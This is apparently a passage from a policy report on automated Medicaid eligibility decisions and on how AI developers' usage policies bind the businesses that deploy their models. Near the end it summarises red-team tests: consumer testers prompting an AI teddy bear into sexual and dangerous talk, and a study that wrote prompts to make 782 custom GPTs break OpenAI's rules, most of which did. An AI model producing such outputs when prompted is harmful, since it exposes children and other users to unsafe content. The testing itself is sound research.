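The 84 percent is not an error rate, because some of those people probably won by sending in missing documents, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Still, such a high figure should have led the state to look for common causes. The appeals process was much better at correcting individual decisions than at getting the software changed. Settling an appeal fixed one person's file, but the state went on using the same code to decide other people's cases.

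### Who paid for the delay

The states had little financial reason to fix the faults quickly. Florida pays about 40 percent of its Medicaid costs and Tennessee about a third, with the federal government paying the rest. When a state wrongly removes someone, it saves its share of that person's care. It may have to pay that share later, but only for people who manage to get back in and have their coverage restored retroactively. Repairing the software takes money and staff time right away. The Tennessee judge did not find that officials had delayed repairs to save money, but the incentive could have slowed repairs without anyone intending it.

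Florida's case offers a rough test of this explanation because the court's order reversed the incentive. After the ruling, the state could not end anyone's family-related Medicaid over income until it had fixed the notices. It told the court that it had paused those terminations as of 23 February 2026. The state then had to pay, for each week of delay, for people it would otherwise have removed, and its lawyers complained about the expense. The federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the order, according to the National Health Law Program's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case*. Florida had until 1 May to send corrected notices to people it had already removed or reinstate them.

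For years the state's lawyers had told the court that fixing the notices would be difficult and costly. By 1 May the state had sent roughly a million corrected notices. Far fewer people received them, because the state often sends duplicates to the same household. The class in the lawsuit numbered nearly 500,000 people.

The mailing showed that Florida could retrieve the missing information and print it. It does not prove that the lawyers were wrong, because sending corrected letters once is easier than rewriting the programs that produce new letters every night. The permanent repair was still unfinished when Florida Trib reported on the case in mid-2026. The state itself estimated that this repair would take four to six months, which is not long compared with the time it had already had.

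Florida appears to have heard by about 2018 that its Medicaid notices confused people, whether or not its staff agreed. That year, University of Minnesota researchers reported, in a study for a commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, that Florida officials were well aware of the confusion. The Florida court would not accept the report as proof of what those officials had believed, but it did accept that the agency had known of the criticism for several years.

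Oregon acted sooner when it had a similar problem. In November 2023 it announced that it would restore medical benefits to people it had found over the income or asset limits in one of its programmes, and would stop closing such cases until it had improved its notices. It was responding to concerns that people did not understand them. Oregon chose to accept the cost of a pause, whereas Florida did so only after it lost a trial.

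The corrected letters have already helped at least one family question a decision. Amy LeBlanc's daughter, who has cerebral palsy, lost Medicaid after a 2024 notice that never mentioned income. The new letter gave the income figure the state had used, $3,727.75 a month, which LeBlanc says left out deductions for her husband's delivery work. The letter did not explain how the state calculated the figure, and she was still waiting for a hearing when Florida Trib interviewed her.

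On 4 November 2026 the appeals court upheld the ruling and left the injunction in place, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*. Florida must keep covering people whose income it considers too high to qualify until its notices meet the court's standard.

Tennessee has faced no comparable pressure. After the 2024 ruling, the judge told the two sides to discuss remedies (Grusin and Edwards, *Case Explainer*, 2024). The following month, the *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2024) confirmed that the decision was not final and that nobody could appeal it yet. More than two years later, there appears to be no public record of a remedy or an appeal. Tennessee had fixed several faults by the trial, but the judge found that it had not yet corrected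 the main problems in its notices and appeals.

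## How far do federal rules constrain the algorithms and AI that states choose?

The courts that ruled against Tennessee and Florida were judging software that had already been in use for years. Federal rules could limit which algorithms a state may use before it adopts them, but they rarely do. They cover whom a state must insure and how it must treat people before it ends their coverage, and they leave the choice of tool largely to the state. In home care for elderly and disabled people, that freedom has led states to use algorithms that produce different results for the same person.

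### One standard, five scoring systems

Medicaid's home and community-based services help people with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating so that they can stay out of nursing homes. To qualify, someone must need the level of care an institution would provide. Federal law requires every state to apply this test and to assess applicants face to face with a standardised tool, but it does not define the level of care. Each state writes its own definition and typically hires consultants to turn it into an algorithm.

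Osman, Paul and Weil compared these algorithms in *Calculated Need* for Upturn, a group that works on the technology of public benefits. Their efforts to obtain the algorithms included records requests to all 50 states, but fewer than half supplied any documents, and four refused outright because of their vendors' proprietary interests (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025, *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*). The researchers obtained five algorithms, two of which state agencies had already released.

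All five start from the same questionnaire, the interRAI Home Care assessment, which has more than 250 questions. The assessor rates activities such as bathing from 0 (independent) to 6 (completely dependent). Each algorithm then uses some of the answers, from 12 in New Jersey to 72 in Nebraska. Some algorithms add up points and compare the total with a threshold, while others check whether the answers match one of several profiles of need. People wrote these scoring rules, and none of them uses machine learning.

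The paper applies each algorithm to the anonymised answers of one real person. This person had heart failure, diabetes and chronic lung disease, had survived a stroke, was incontinent, and needed help with dressing, washing, housework and shopping. Missouri had paid for their home care for years, until a new algorithm found them ineligible.

| Jurisdiction | What the algorithm requires | Result for the same person |
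|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | A match with one of four profiles of need | Eligible |
| Mississippi | 50 points | Eligible, with 87.5 |
| Missouri | 18 points | Ineligible, with 9 |
| Washington, DC | 9 points | Ineligible, with 7 |
| New Jersey | A match with one of three profiles of need | Ineligible |

Small scoring choices add up to these differences. For example, the person could bathe alone once someone had set things up, which earned a point in Washington, DC, but none in Missouri, where bathing counts only if the person needs more help than that. Someone who needs limited assistance with three daily activities, and has no other needs, could qualify in New Jersey but would score 3 of the 9 points required in Washington.

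One case can show that the algorithms disagree, but not how often. The authors chose someone Missouri had just dropped, and people near the eligibility cutoff in one state are probably the most likely to get different answers elsewhere. The authors are also campaigning for universal home care and believe that no algorithm of this kind can be good, but their comparison doesn't depend on that belief, because anyone with the five sets of scoring rules can repeat it.

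Federal law left the definition to the states, so most of this variation does not show that they weakened a federal safeguard. The evidence of weakening is better where a state turns its own regulation into an algorithm. Missouri applies the same regulations to nursing homes and home care, and federal law requires the same standard for both. Yet a nursing-home applicant can score points for needing help on stairs, while the home-care questionnaire excludes stairs from its question about getting around. The regulations give points for the therapy sessions a person is supposed to have each week, but the home-care algorithm counts only sessions that took place in the past seven days. A person who missed a week of therapy may therefore get no points instead of three.

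### Choosing how many people qualify

Nebraska and its consultants openly discussed how a scoring rule would affect who qualified for home care. The state hired the consultancy Optumas to build its home-care algorithm, which came into use in July 2021, and asked it to keep the number of people who qualified roughly the same. When tests showed that Nebraska would approve a larger share of people than five other states, the consultants asked whether officials really wanted that. According to minutes that Osman and colleagues obtained, the consultants told the state that "it is up to you" whether to tighten the rules, and mentioned that some states adjust theirs to fit the budget.

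Nebraska declined the offer. One official worried more about turning away an eligible person than about approving an ineligible one, and thought a high approval rate "aligns with our values". The right body made this choice knowingly, but it discussed the offer in private meetings, and a different official could have accepted just as privately. Changing a regulation requires public notice and a chance to comment, but changing how an algorithm scores that regulation often does not. For this reason, Osman and colleagues compare these algorithms to a dial that states can turn to control spending.

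Missouri published its proposed algorithm in December 2018. Before it took effect, Upturn and a legal aid group ran it on a sample of real assessments and found that it would disqualify as many as 66 percent of the people then receiving care. The state had not intended a cut of that size. It revised the algorithm and hired the consultancy Mercer to test the new version, which would have disqualified 19 percent. The state then revised it again and estimated that the final version, fully in use since October 2024, would disqualify 8 to 9 percent, but it did not audit that version.

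Arkansas had already faced a similar dispute. In 2016 it adopted an algorithm that cut care hours for nearly half the people in its programme. Lawyers challenged the algorithm itself instead of appealing each reduction separately. In 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order blocking the algorithm because the state had probably not given the public adequate notice of the change.

### Why federal AI safeguards mostly miss the states

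A state that replaced its scoring rules with machine learning would face few additional federal requirements. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the main federal safeguards for government AI in March 2024, in memo M-24-10. The memo set rules for how federal agencies manage the risks of their own AI, with stricter duties where a system could affect people's rights or safety. In April 2025 the office replaced it with M-25-21, which promotes faster adoption but keeps minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. Those practices remain in force but bind federal agencies, not states.

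Similar tools can therefore fall under different rules. In 2025 the federal government announced plans to use AI in some states to help decide whether Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, will pay for certain treatments. A memo about federal agencies' own AI is relevant to that project. Jones and Rogers describe how states and private Medicaid plans also use AI and rule-based algorithms to approve treatments in advance, but the memo does not govern a state's choice of tool.

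The federal health department, HHS (2024), published a separate plan for the use of AI in state and local benefits, as an executive order by President Biden had required. The plan sorts uses by risk and presumes that a tool affects people's rights if it decides eligibility or recommends a decision to a caseworker. A public chatbot might affect them, depending on how the state uses it, while software that only transcribes scanned forms probably won't. The plan also warns about managers setting a pace too fast for staff to properly review a system's recommendations.

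These distinctions are sensible, but the plan's recommendations are, in its own words, "not mandatory". President Trump revoked the executive order behind the plan in January 2025. Whatever the plan's formal status now, a state breaks no federal rule merely by ignoring its advice. The plan also applies directly only to AI. HHS encouraged states to follow the same principles for other automated systems but did not change how it oversees those systems, so even in 2024 the plan had little bearing on the rule-based software behind the failures in Tennessee and Florida.

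Neither memo nor the plan makes a state's Medicaid money depend on how it tests or supervises AI. Federal funding does come with older, more general conditions. A state must give proper notice, offer hearings and keep responsibility for eligibility decisions, whatever technology it uses. Adding AI to a new system doesn't remove any need for federal approval. These conditions can give substantial protection, since a wrongful termination is just as unlawful when a model causes it. But the notice and hearing rules mostly help after a wrong decision, and they don't require a state to measure a model's error rate before using it.

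Advocates told Axios in June 2026 that they saw little evidence of safeguards around the AI that states were adopting for benefits. States may have internal controls that the public cannot see, and no general federal rule requires states to publish them.

### What the work requirement asks of state systems

The Medicaid work requirement that begins on 1 January 2027 will bring one of the largest changes to states' eligibility systems in years. It applies to adults aged 19 to 64 in the group that became eligible under the Affordable Care Act, which had roughly 20 million members in the 2025 fiscal year. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), which summarizes the regulation the agency issued in June, explains the process.

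A person meets the requirement in a given month by working, volunteering or taking part in a work programme for 80 hours, by studying at least half-time, or by combining these activities. Earning at least $580 in the month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage, is also enough by itself. Many people are exempt, including pregnant women, parents of children under 14, and people who are disabled or "medically frail".

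The state must first look for proof in data it can already use, such as wage records. If it finds none, it sends a notice and gives the person 30 days to show that they comply or are exempt. It can reject an application or end coverage only after those 30 days. People who lose coverage may reapply at any time.

Software can easily do some of these checks, such as comparing a monthly wage with $580, if the wage data are recent. Confirming 80 hours of volunteering at a food bank is much harder. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that people may generally rely on their own declaration only once during a continuous period of enrollment, and must provide documents after that.

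Medical frailty is harder still. Congress listed categories of people who count as medically frail, such as those with a substance use disorder or a serious or complex medical condition. CMS added that the condition must significantly impair the person's ability to meet the requirement. It argued that the law implied this, because someone who can work is not frail in the relevant sense. Mintz's *What Do Medicaid Community Engagement Requirements Mean* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, objects that some people can work only because Medicaid pays for their treatment, and may become too ill to work if they lose coverage.

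The added test also limits what software can decide. A program can find a diagnosis of depression in a person's medical claims, but the diagnosis code does not show whether that person can hold a job, so a state has to review individual cases or find a rough proxy for impairment. Before the rule came out, ten states told Tolbert and colleagues that they had identified or planned to identify specific diagnosis and treatment codes for this exemption. A diagnosis alone is no longer enough to qualify, but those lists may still help states find people who are likely to.

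The regulation covers data and responsibility more than particular technologies, and CMS's summary of it lists no separate duties for AI. CMS (2026) requires states to use data that make their decisions auditable. States could find this difficult with a model whose reasoning nobody can trace. However, the stated aim is to help CMS oversee the states, and records kept for an auditor do not necessarily explain a decision to the enrollee. The regulation also applies a conflict-of-interest rule to contractors. Private health plans may tell a state about a member's condition, but they may not decide whether that member is eligible or has complied.

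States that cannot be ready in time may ask for a temporary exemption if they have made a good-faith effort. In November 2026, CMS announced a simpler option, a delay through 30 June 2027. CMS urged states to "maximize automated verification" and "strongly encourages" them, without requiring them, to test how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting data. A test with conflicting data might have exposed some of the faults in Tennessee's system before people lost coverage.

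### What states plan to automate

The deadline has left states little time to choose new technology carefully. Mello and Nagireddy, in an article summarised by Stanford Health Policy, count six state agencies that have committed to using AI for the work requirement and 21 more that are considering it. These figures match an early 2026 survey by Tolbert and colleagues, which recorded those 21 states as not having made a final decision. Some of them may have had little interest in AI, so "considering" may be too strong a word.

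The six states are Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma. Their plans carry different levels of risk. Five intend to use AI to process documents, where it might misread a payslip. Two plan to use it to search medical claims for codes that suggest frailty, and three will let it deal directly with enrollees. Missouri officials told The Beacon (2026), a local news outlet, that AI could answer questions about enrollment and automate parts of the state's Medicaid system. Experts interviewed by the outlet thought AI could reduce confusion over paperwork but needed careful testing.

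Mello and Nagireddy would limit AI in a similar way. They think it is good at extracting facts from messy documents and at approving people whose data clearly show that they qualify, which would give staff more time for difficult cases. They would not use it for decisions that need more judgement, such as whether someone is medically frail. A paper in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2026, described in Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Could Help to Implement Health Policy*, also suggests that AI could help states keep eligible people enrolled. That is plausible, because if software finds proof of someone's job, they don't need to fill in a form that they might never return.

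However, AI cannot find proof that nobody has recorded. State officials in focus groups run by Tolbert and colleagues estimated that data matching could confirm the status of 60 to 80 percent of the current enrollees who will face the requirement. They knew little about the rest. One state said vendors' new products probably would not supply data on the people it expected to have the most trouble with, such as gig workers, homeless people and those who are medically frail. New applicants are also hard to verify because they have no Medicaid claims history to search.

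Some states are concentrating on their existing checks instead. StateScoop's *States are racing to update their 'ex parte' Medicaid systems* reports that some officials are expanding automatic renewal and do not plan to buy new technology. This could help more than a chatbot would, because people who are renewed automatically have no form to fill in and no questions to ask.

Thirty states plan to keep their existing contractors, and another six will use both existing and new ones. No state in the survey planned to replace its contractor altogether. Of the 30, 16 use Deloitte, whose Texas system was the subject of the 2024 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. Keeping a contractor can still be reasonable. Officials said that buying a new system takes too long and that many new products are untested. But it also means adding a complicated new requirement to systems that, in many cases,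 were still recovering from the errors of 2023.

### A penalty for one kind of error

Lowering a model's cutoff for renewing enrollment usually keeps more eligible people enrolled, but also more ineligible people. Federal penalties will give states a reason to set the cutoff high. From 2029, states will face financial penalties if their eligibility error rate exceeds 3 percent, according to Stanford Health Policy. The rate counts only errors that keep ineligible people enrolled, so a state could wrongly remove thousands of eligible people without raising it.

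A hypothetical example shows how this could affect the choice of cutoff. Suppose a state cannot confirm the eligibility of 10,000 enrollees from simple data checks, and that 8,000 of them are eligible and 2,000 are not. A model scores each person from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be eligible. The state renews everyone at or above the cutoff and sends the others a notice. For simplicity, assume that nobody answers the notice and everyone who was sent one loses coverage.

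| Cutoff (invented figures) | Eligible people removed | Ineligible people kept | All mistakes | Error rate that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 160 | 1,000 | 1,160 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 5.3% |
| 80 | 2,000 | 150 | 2,150 | 2.4% |

The last column shows the percentage of renewed people who are ineligible. At a cutoff of 80, the state renews 6,000 eligible people and 150 ineligible ones, so the rate is 150 out of 6,150, or 2.4 percent. This is the only cutoff in the table with a rate below 3 percent, but it also produces the most mistakes overall and removes a quarter of the eligible people.

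If the state can afford the staff, it could do better by renewing people who score 80 or more, sending notices to those below 30, and having caseworkers examine the 2,690 people in between. If the caseworkers judged all of these cases correctly, the state would remove only 160 eligible people and keep 150 ineligible ones, for a rate of 1.9 percent. In practice, they would make some mistakes and need time. In the survey by Tolbert and colleagues, 14 states planned to increase their capacity to process cases, nine had no such plans and 20 had not decided.

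The example exaggerates the pressure in one respect. A real error rate, which would measure improper payments rather than people, would cover far more of a state's Medicaid programme than this difficult group, so a state with very few errors elsewhere could tolerate more of them here. Even so, the incentive already seems to be affecting how states design their systems. Officials in the focus groups said they were taking the penalties into account in their programming, and might be more cautious about which data they accept as proof. If a state rejects a doubtful record that is correct, an eligible person has to find better evidence.

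Penalising improper enrollment makes sense, since Medicaid spent about $200 billion on this group of adults in the 2025 fiscal year. States also have some reason to avoid wrongful removals, because enrollees can appeal or sue and CMS can demand corrective action from a state that breaks the new rules. But a lawsuit is uncertain and can take years, as the Florida case did, while a state can calculate its exposure to the 3 percent penalty in advance. The National Health Law Program argues in *A Promise Unfulfilled* that CMS and the states should give wrongful denials and terminations as much attention as improper spending. The most direct way to do so would be to add a second error rate that measures how often states remove eligible people.

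Without a federal rule on the cutoff, it matters a great deal who picks it. Mello and Nagireddy would leave that choice to states, but want models to minimise wrongful removals. Nebraska's home-care officials had the same kind of choice and accepted a high approval rate. They faced no penalty that counted only one kind of mistake.

### Early results from Nebraska

Nebraska began enforcing the work requirement on 1 May 2026, eight months before it had to. Its existing system appeared fairly capable. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* reports that in September 2025 the state used data it already held to renew 88 percent of the people who kept their coverage, though the average for the previous six months was 69 percent. Even then, 53 percent of those who lost coverage lost it for procedural reasons.

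Nebraska also prepared a list of diagnosis codes for the medical frailty exemption. An executive quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in* said the list ran to 290 pages and praised the range of evidence the state would accept.

Nobody should have lost coverage under Nebraska's new work requirement in the first few months, because people get 30 days to respond. But PBS News' *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* describes a person who reported being unemployed at renewal and was wrongly disenrolled. Pradhan's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that a hospital told Eli McCreary of Omaha that he had lost his Medicaid shortly after doctors diagnosed him with kidney cancer. Clinics and advocacy groups in Nebraska described a rollout full of problems, and Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) warned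 of avoidable barriers to coverage.

These accounts come from critics and people who had problems, so they can't show how common the errors are. The state's own figures are more useful. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) examined data from the months after the launch and found that paperwork caused more of the coverage losses than failure to work did. That fits the pattern of 2023. The finding doesn't show how AI will perform, because Nebraska was not among the six states that had reported plans to use it.

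Nebraska's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, told Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that he would watch the number of appeals as the "ultimate bellwether" of whether the state had got the process right. A rise in appeals would be a useful warning, but a low number would offer much less reassurance, as the experience of Florida and Tennessee showed. The state could learn more by checking whether a random sample of the people it removed had been working or exempt.

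Other states have until 11 December to tell CMS whether they will take the six-month delay, which would give them time to run such checks before anyone loses coverage. By 20 November, four states, including Connecticut and California, had said they planned to take it (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). California is one of the six states planning to use AI, so it could compare the system's results with caseworkers' decisions for several months before enforcement begins.

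## How do developers' usage policies bind the businesses that build on their models?

A state that uses a commercial AI model to help decide who keeps Medicaid may face stricter rules from the model's developer than from the federal government. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists decisions about public benefits, including termination, among its high-risk uses. Before anyone acts on the model's recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it, and the customer must tell the enrollee that AI was involved. The federal Medicaid rules impose no such AI-specific duties. But a usage policy is a private contract. It protects the enrollee only if the customer follows it, or if the developer discovers a violation and acts on it.

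### What the policies require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit some uses outright, such as producing child sexual abuse material, malware or scams. They differ more over uses they allow only under certain conditions.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as insurance, housing, medicine and essential government services without human review. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights in similar areas, including social welfare, unless a human supervises them. Developers who build on Google's Gemini models must also accept the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which bar them from giving medical advice or making apps that people under 18 are likely to use.

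| Developer | When a human must be involved | Telling the person affected | Products for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before an automated high-stakes action | No general duty in the usage policy | Allowed, but must not endanger or sexualise minors |
| Anthropic | Before high-risk advice or decisions take effect, unless wholly favourable | Required | Allowed under extra guidelines |
| Google | When an automated decision would materially harm someone's rights | No general duty in the usage policy | Banned for apps built on the Gemini API |

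Under Anthropic's exception for favourable decisions, a state could let Claude, Anthropic's model, renew someone's Medicaid coverage without a reviewer, but would need a reviewer to end it. Human review would therefore remain where a mistake would hurt the enrollee. The federal penalty due in 2029 gives states more reason to review renewals than terminations, because it counts only mistakes in the enrollee's favour.

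Anthropic also requires no review when the model only applies a fixed rule and makes no judgement about the person. This exception is less reassuring because the household test that removed eligible children in 2023 was a fixed rule.

The policies also leave room for argument about what counts as review. Anthropic says the reviewer must have relevant training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one. OpenAI's and Google's policies do not define human review or supervision, so a deployer could have one employee approve hundreds of decisions an hour and claim to have complied.

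Developers can rewrite these duties at any time. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. A company that used Claude to rank job applicants could have argued that the requirements did not apply because only its own managers saw the output. The current version closes that gap by listing candidate ranking as a high-risk use. It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents.

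### Who answers for the user

A developer cannot negotiate with every user of every app, so it makes the deployer responsible for what they do. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the deployer is responsible for everything people do through its application. It promises not to break OpenAI's policies or permit its users to break them. If a user with an account breaks them, OpenAI can ask the deployer to suspend that account, and can suspend it directly if the deployer is slow to act. OpenAI can also cut off the deployer's own access.

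The agreement backs these promises with financial liability. If someone sues OpenAI over a customer's application, the customer must defend OpenAI and pay the damages. The agreement limits most liability to what the customer paid in the previous year, but this obligation has no limit. This gives a large company a strong reason to be careful, but a small toy maker on another continent may have little to lose.

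A flow-down clause, in the strict sense, requires a customer to impose the same duties on its own customers. OpenAI's agreement is mostly looser, holding a deployer responsible for its users without requiring it to show them the policy. For synthetic voices, however, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a true flow-down clause, which requires customers to disclose that the speech is AI-generated and to make their users do the same. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require organisations on its workplace plans to tell their staff that the Usage Policy applies.

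Anthropic also words its policy to cover the end users of any product built on Claude. This may add little, because a contract usually binds only people who have agreed to it. A product has to disclose that it uses AI but doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic, so its users may not know the policy exists.

### When another company stands in between

Some businesses buy access through a reseller, which may do little more than take the order and send the invoice. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to US government agencies, publishes the terms for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI (2026) holds these buyers responsible for their users in the same words it uses for direct customers. The General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, approved those terms in April. Anthropic requires customers who order through a reseller to help it verify who they are and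 how they use the service, and its *K12 terms* place the same duty on schools. In these arrangements, the developer can still enforce its terms directly against the customer and suspend the account.

When a cloud platform runs the model on its own servers, the platform sees the traffic and controls the accounts, and what the developer learns depends on its contract with the platform. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, noted that these contracts often include use restrictions but that it was unclear how far they altered the developer's own policy.

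The data platform Databricks gives its customers a dated copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation. The copy repeats the prohibitions word for word. Customers can't tell from it whether Databricks or OpenAI will monitor their use, because OpenAI wrote the text for its services in general. OpenAI has also replaced that version, so any intermediary that hands out a copy has to keep it up to date.

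A developer may not know that a product uses its model. In December 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group that had tested the AI teddy bear a month earlier, reported that a talking bunny sold for children aged three and up gave inappropriate answers. Its maker, Alilo, advertised it as running on a small OpenAI model, according to Futurism. OpenAI told Ars Technica (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*) that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain. Either the advertising was false or the requests came through someone else's account. OpenAI said it was investigating, but it had found no Alilo account to suspend.

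OpenAI's November 2026 policy partly addresses this problem by requiring prior approval for any service that lets third parties use OpenAI's models directly. The requirement does not cover ordinary applications built on a model, so a company that puts a model in a toy does not need approval.

### How developers check compliance

OpenAI once reviewed developers' applications before their release. According to its policy's changelog, in October 2022 it stopped requiring developers to wait for approval after submitting an application, and in November it stopped requiring them to register applications. From then on it relied on automated and manual monitoring.

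The change is understandable because reviewing each product by hand would have held back thousands of harmless ones. But it removed OpenAI's chance to ask developers who their users would be, which the requests alone may not reveal.

Klyman collected the usage policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's contained 46, and the policy of Writer, a smaller company, contained 14. Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, while only seven explicitly mentioned weapons. Klyman recorded a restriction only where a policy used nearly identical language, so a developer with a broad ban on illegal activity could have a low count and still forbid a great deal. Even so, a business that uses models from several developers has to reconcile their different lists.

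Klyman also found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the US government required developers to enforce them. Twelve of the 30 developers released their main model's parameters openly. Such developers usually rely on licences to restrict use, but they have no traffic to check for violations.

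Developers now disclose more about how they enforce their policies. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* explains that the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse and notifies violators. Repeated violations can lead to restrictions, which people may appeal. For paid use of the Gemini API, Google logs prompts and responses for a limited time to detect violations. It may also review applications that loosen its safety settings. Anthropic lists its sanctions, which range from a warning to termination.

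None of these pages gives the number of deployers the company investigated or the share it found in breach. Anthropic has separately published totals of banned accounts, but these cannot show how many violations went unnoticed. Most of what outsiders know about compliance still comes from particular incidents and independent tests.

### The teddy bear that changed suppliers

The best-documented incident involves Kumma, the $99 bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. PIRG published its tests of the toy on 13 November 2025. When the testers mentioned sexual "kink", the bear explained it and asked about the user's own preferences. In conversations lasting up to an hour, it brought up new sexual topics and became more graphic.

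Kumma's default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but customers could choose others. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the advice on where to find knives and pills and how to light matches came from tests with a model from the French company Mistral. If so, OpenAI's policy applied to only some of the conversations that caused the outcry.

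The testers were adults who introduced the sexual topics themselves, so their results do not show how often a child would hear such content. But Landymore describes the prompting as simple, if persistent, and a children's toy ought to withstand that. OpenAI's rule on minors was clear, but neither the model's training nor OpenAI's monitoring had stopped the bear before PIRG reported it. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week of the report.

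FoloToy withdrew its toys, carried out what it called a full week of rigorous review, and was selling them again before the end of November. Reports then conflicted over which model the bear used. Landymore found OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking on the web page where owners choose a model. The news agency AFP reported in eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

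FoloToy's own description is the better evidence of what it sold by default, so the default was most likely the Coze chatbot. The underlying model is still uncertain, since Coze is a platform for building chatbots. The menu shows only that FoloToy offered OpenAI's models as options. OpenAI and FoloToy did not reply when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension, so his evidence doesn't fully support his headline. Both reports could also be accurate, because owners could use the menu to switch models.

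On either reading, the suspension did little to protect the bear's next owner. OpenAI could withdraw its own models from the product, but it had no power over ByteDance or Mistral. FoloToy only needed another supplier, and whether the bear became safer depended on that supplier's model and FoloToy's own filters.

### What developers ask at sign-up

PIRG then tested whether developers would ask about a product before giving access to a model. According to Futurism, it found "no substantive vetting questions" when it signed up with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

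NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, published in March 2026, adds that PIRG was able to build a simulated AI teddy bear on the platforms of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. This did not necessarily breach Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules, since both allow products for children under conditions. Google's result is the most significant because Google does not allow such products, yet it asked PIRG nothing that would have revealed that the product was for children.

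PIRG also found more than two dozen toys advertised online as using leading AI models. Such claims may be untrue, as Alilo's bunny showed, so the count doesn't establish how many toys violate developers' policies. But a developer could run the same search and ask each seller which account its toy uses.

A question at sign-up would catch companies that have not read the terms, though it will not stop one that is determined to lie. It would also create a record. If a toy maker has stated in writing that its product is for adults, the developer has grounds to close the account as soon as it sees the toy on sale.

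### Measured compliance in OpenAI's own store

Incidents and sign-up tests cannot show how common violations are. The closest thing to a measured rate comes from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files and can share. OpenAI makes the builder solely responsible for following its policies, and it can remove a GPT at any time without notice. When OpenAI introduced separate rules for builders in January 2024, the penalties also included warnings and exclusion from its GPT Store, according to *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024).

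Rodríguez, Seymour, Del Alamo and Such (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 GPTs from the store in three categories where OpenAI's rules were likely to matter: romantic companions, cybersecurity tools and academic helpers. Their software collected the GPTs, wrote prompts meant to make each one break a relevant rule, and had a language model judge the replies. When checked against replies that people had labelled by hand, the method scored 0.975 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms.

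Of the GPTs the researchers tested, 58.7 percent showed signs of breaking the policy. This rate doesn't represent the whole store, because they picked risky categories and used prompts meant to provoke violations. It is still a poor result, since OpenAI runs the store on its own servers and can inspect every GPT. Popular GPTs were as likely to comply as others, so users could not treat popularity as a sign of safety.

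The researchers traced most of the violations to behaviour the GPTs inherited from OpenAI's underlying models rather than to anything the builders added. This complicates the idea that safeguards weaken as they move away from the body that set them. OpenAI forbade certain outputs in its policy but had not trained its models to refuse them reliably, and it made builders responsible for the ones the models failed to refuse. A builder who writes a few paragraphs of instructions has limited means of preventing those outputs.

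### The cost of strict enforcement

If developers are missing violations, they could monitor more closely and suspend more readily, but this would also harm people who have done nothing wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, a company with 60 employees who relied on Claude for their daily work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's message cited its usage policy without identifying a violation, and that the company could appeal only through an online form. Belo regained access 15 hours later, after its chief executive's complaint had spread on social media. The suspension was a false positive, probably from an automated system.

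One case does not show how often this happens, but Belo was given no reason it could contest, and neither were the people who received Florida's Medicaid notices. Belo's chief executive was at least able to make the complaint public, which a less visible customer might not be able to do. If a developer gave clear reasons and had a person review appeals quickly, it could act on weaker suspicions and do less damage when it was wrong.

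Klyman warned that strict enforcement can obstruct researchers and limit beneficial uses. OpenAI's current policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids deliberate attempts to get around its safeguards without prior permission. Both companies have reason to deter attackers who call themselves researchers. But OpenAI's rule, read literally, would cover a study like the one of custom GPTs, so OpenAI would decide who may test its own enforcement.

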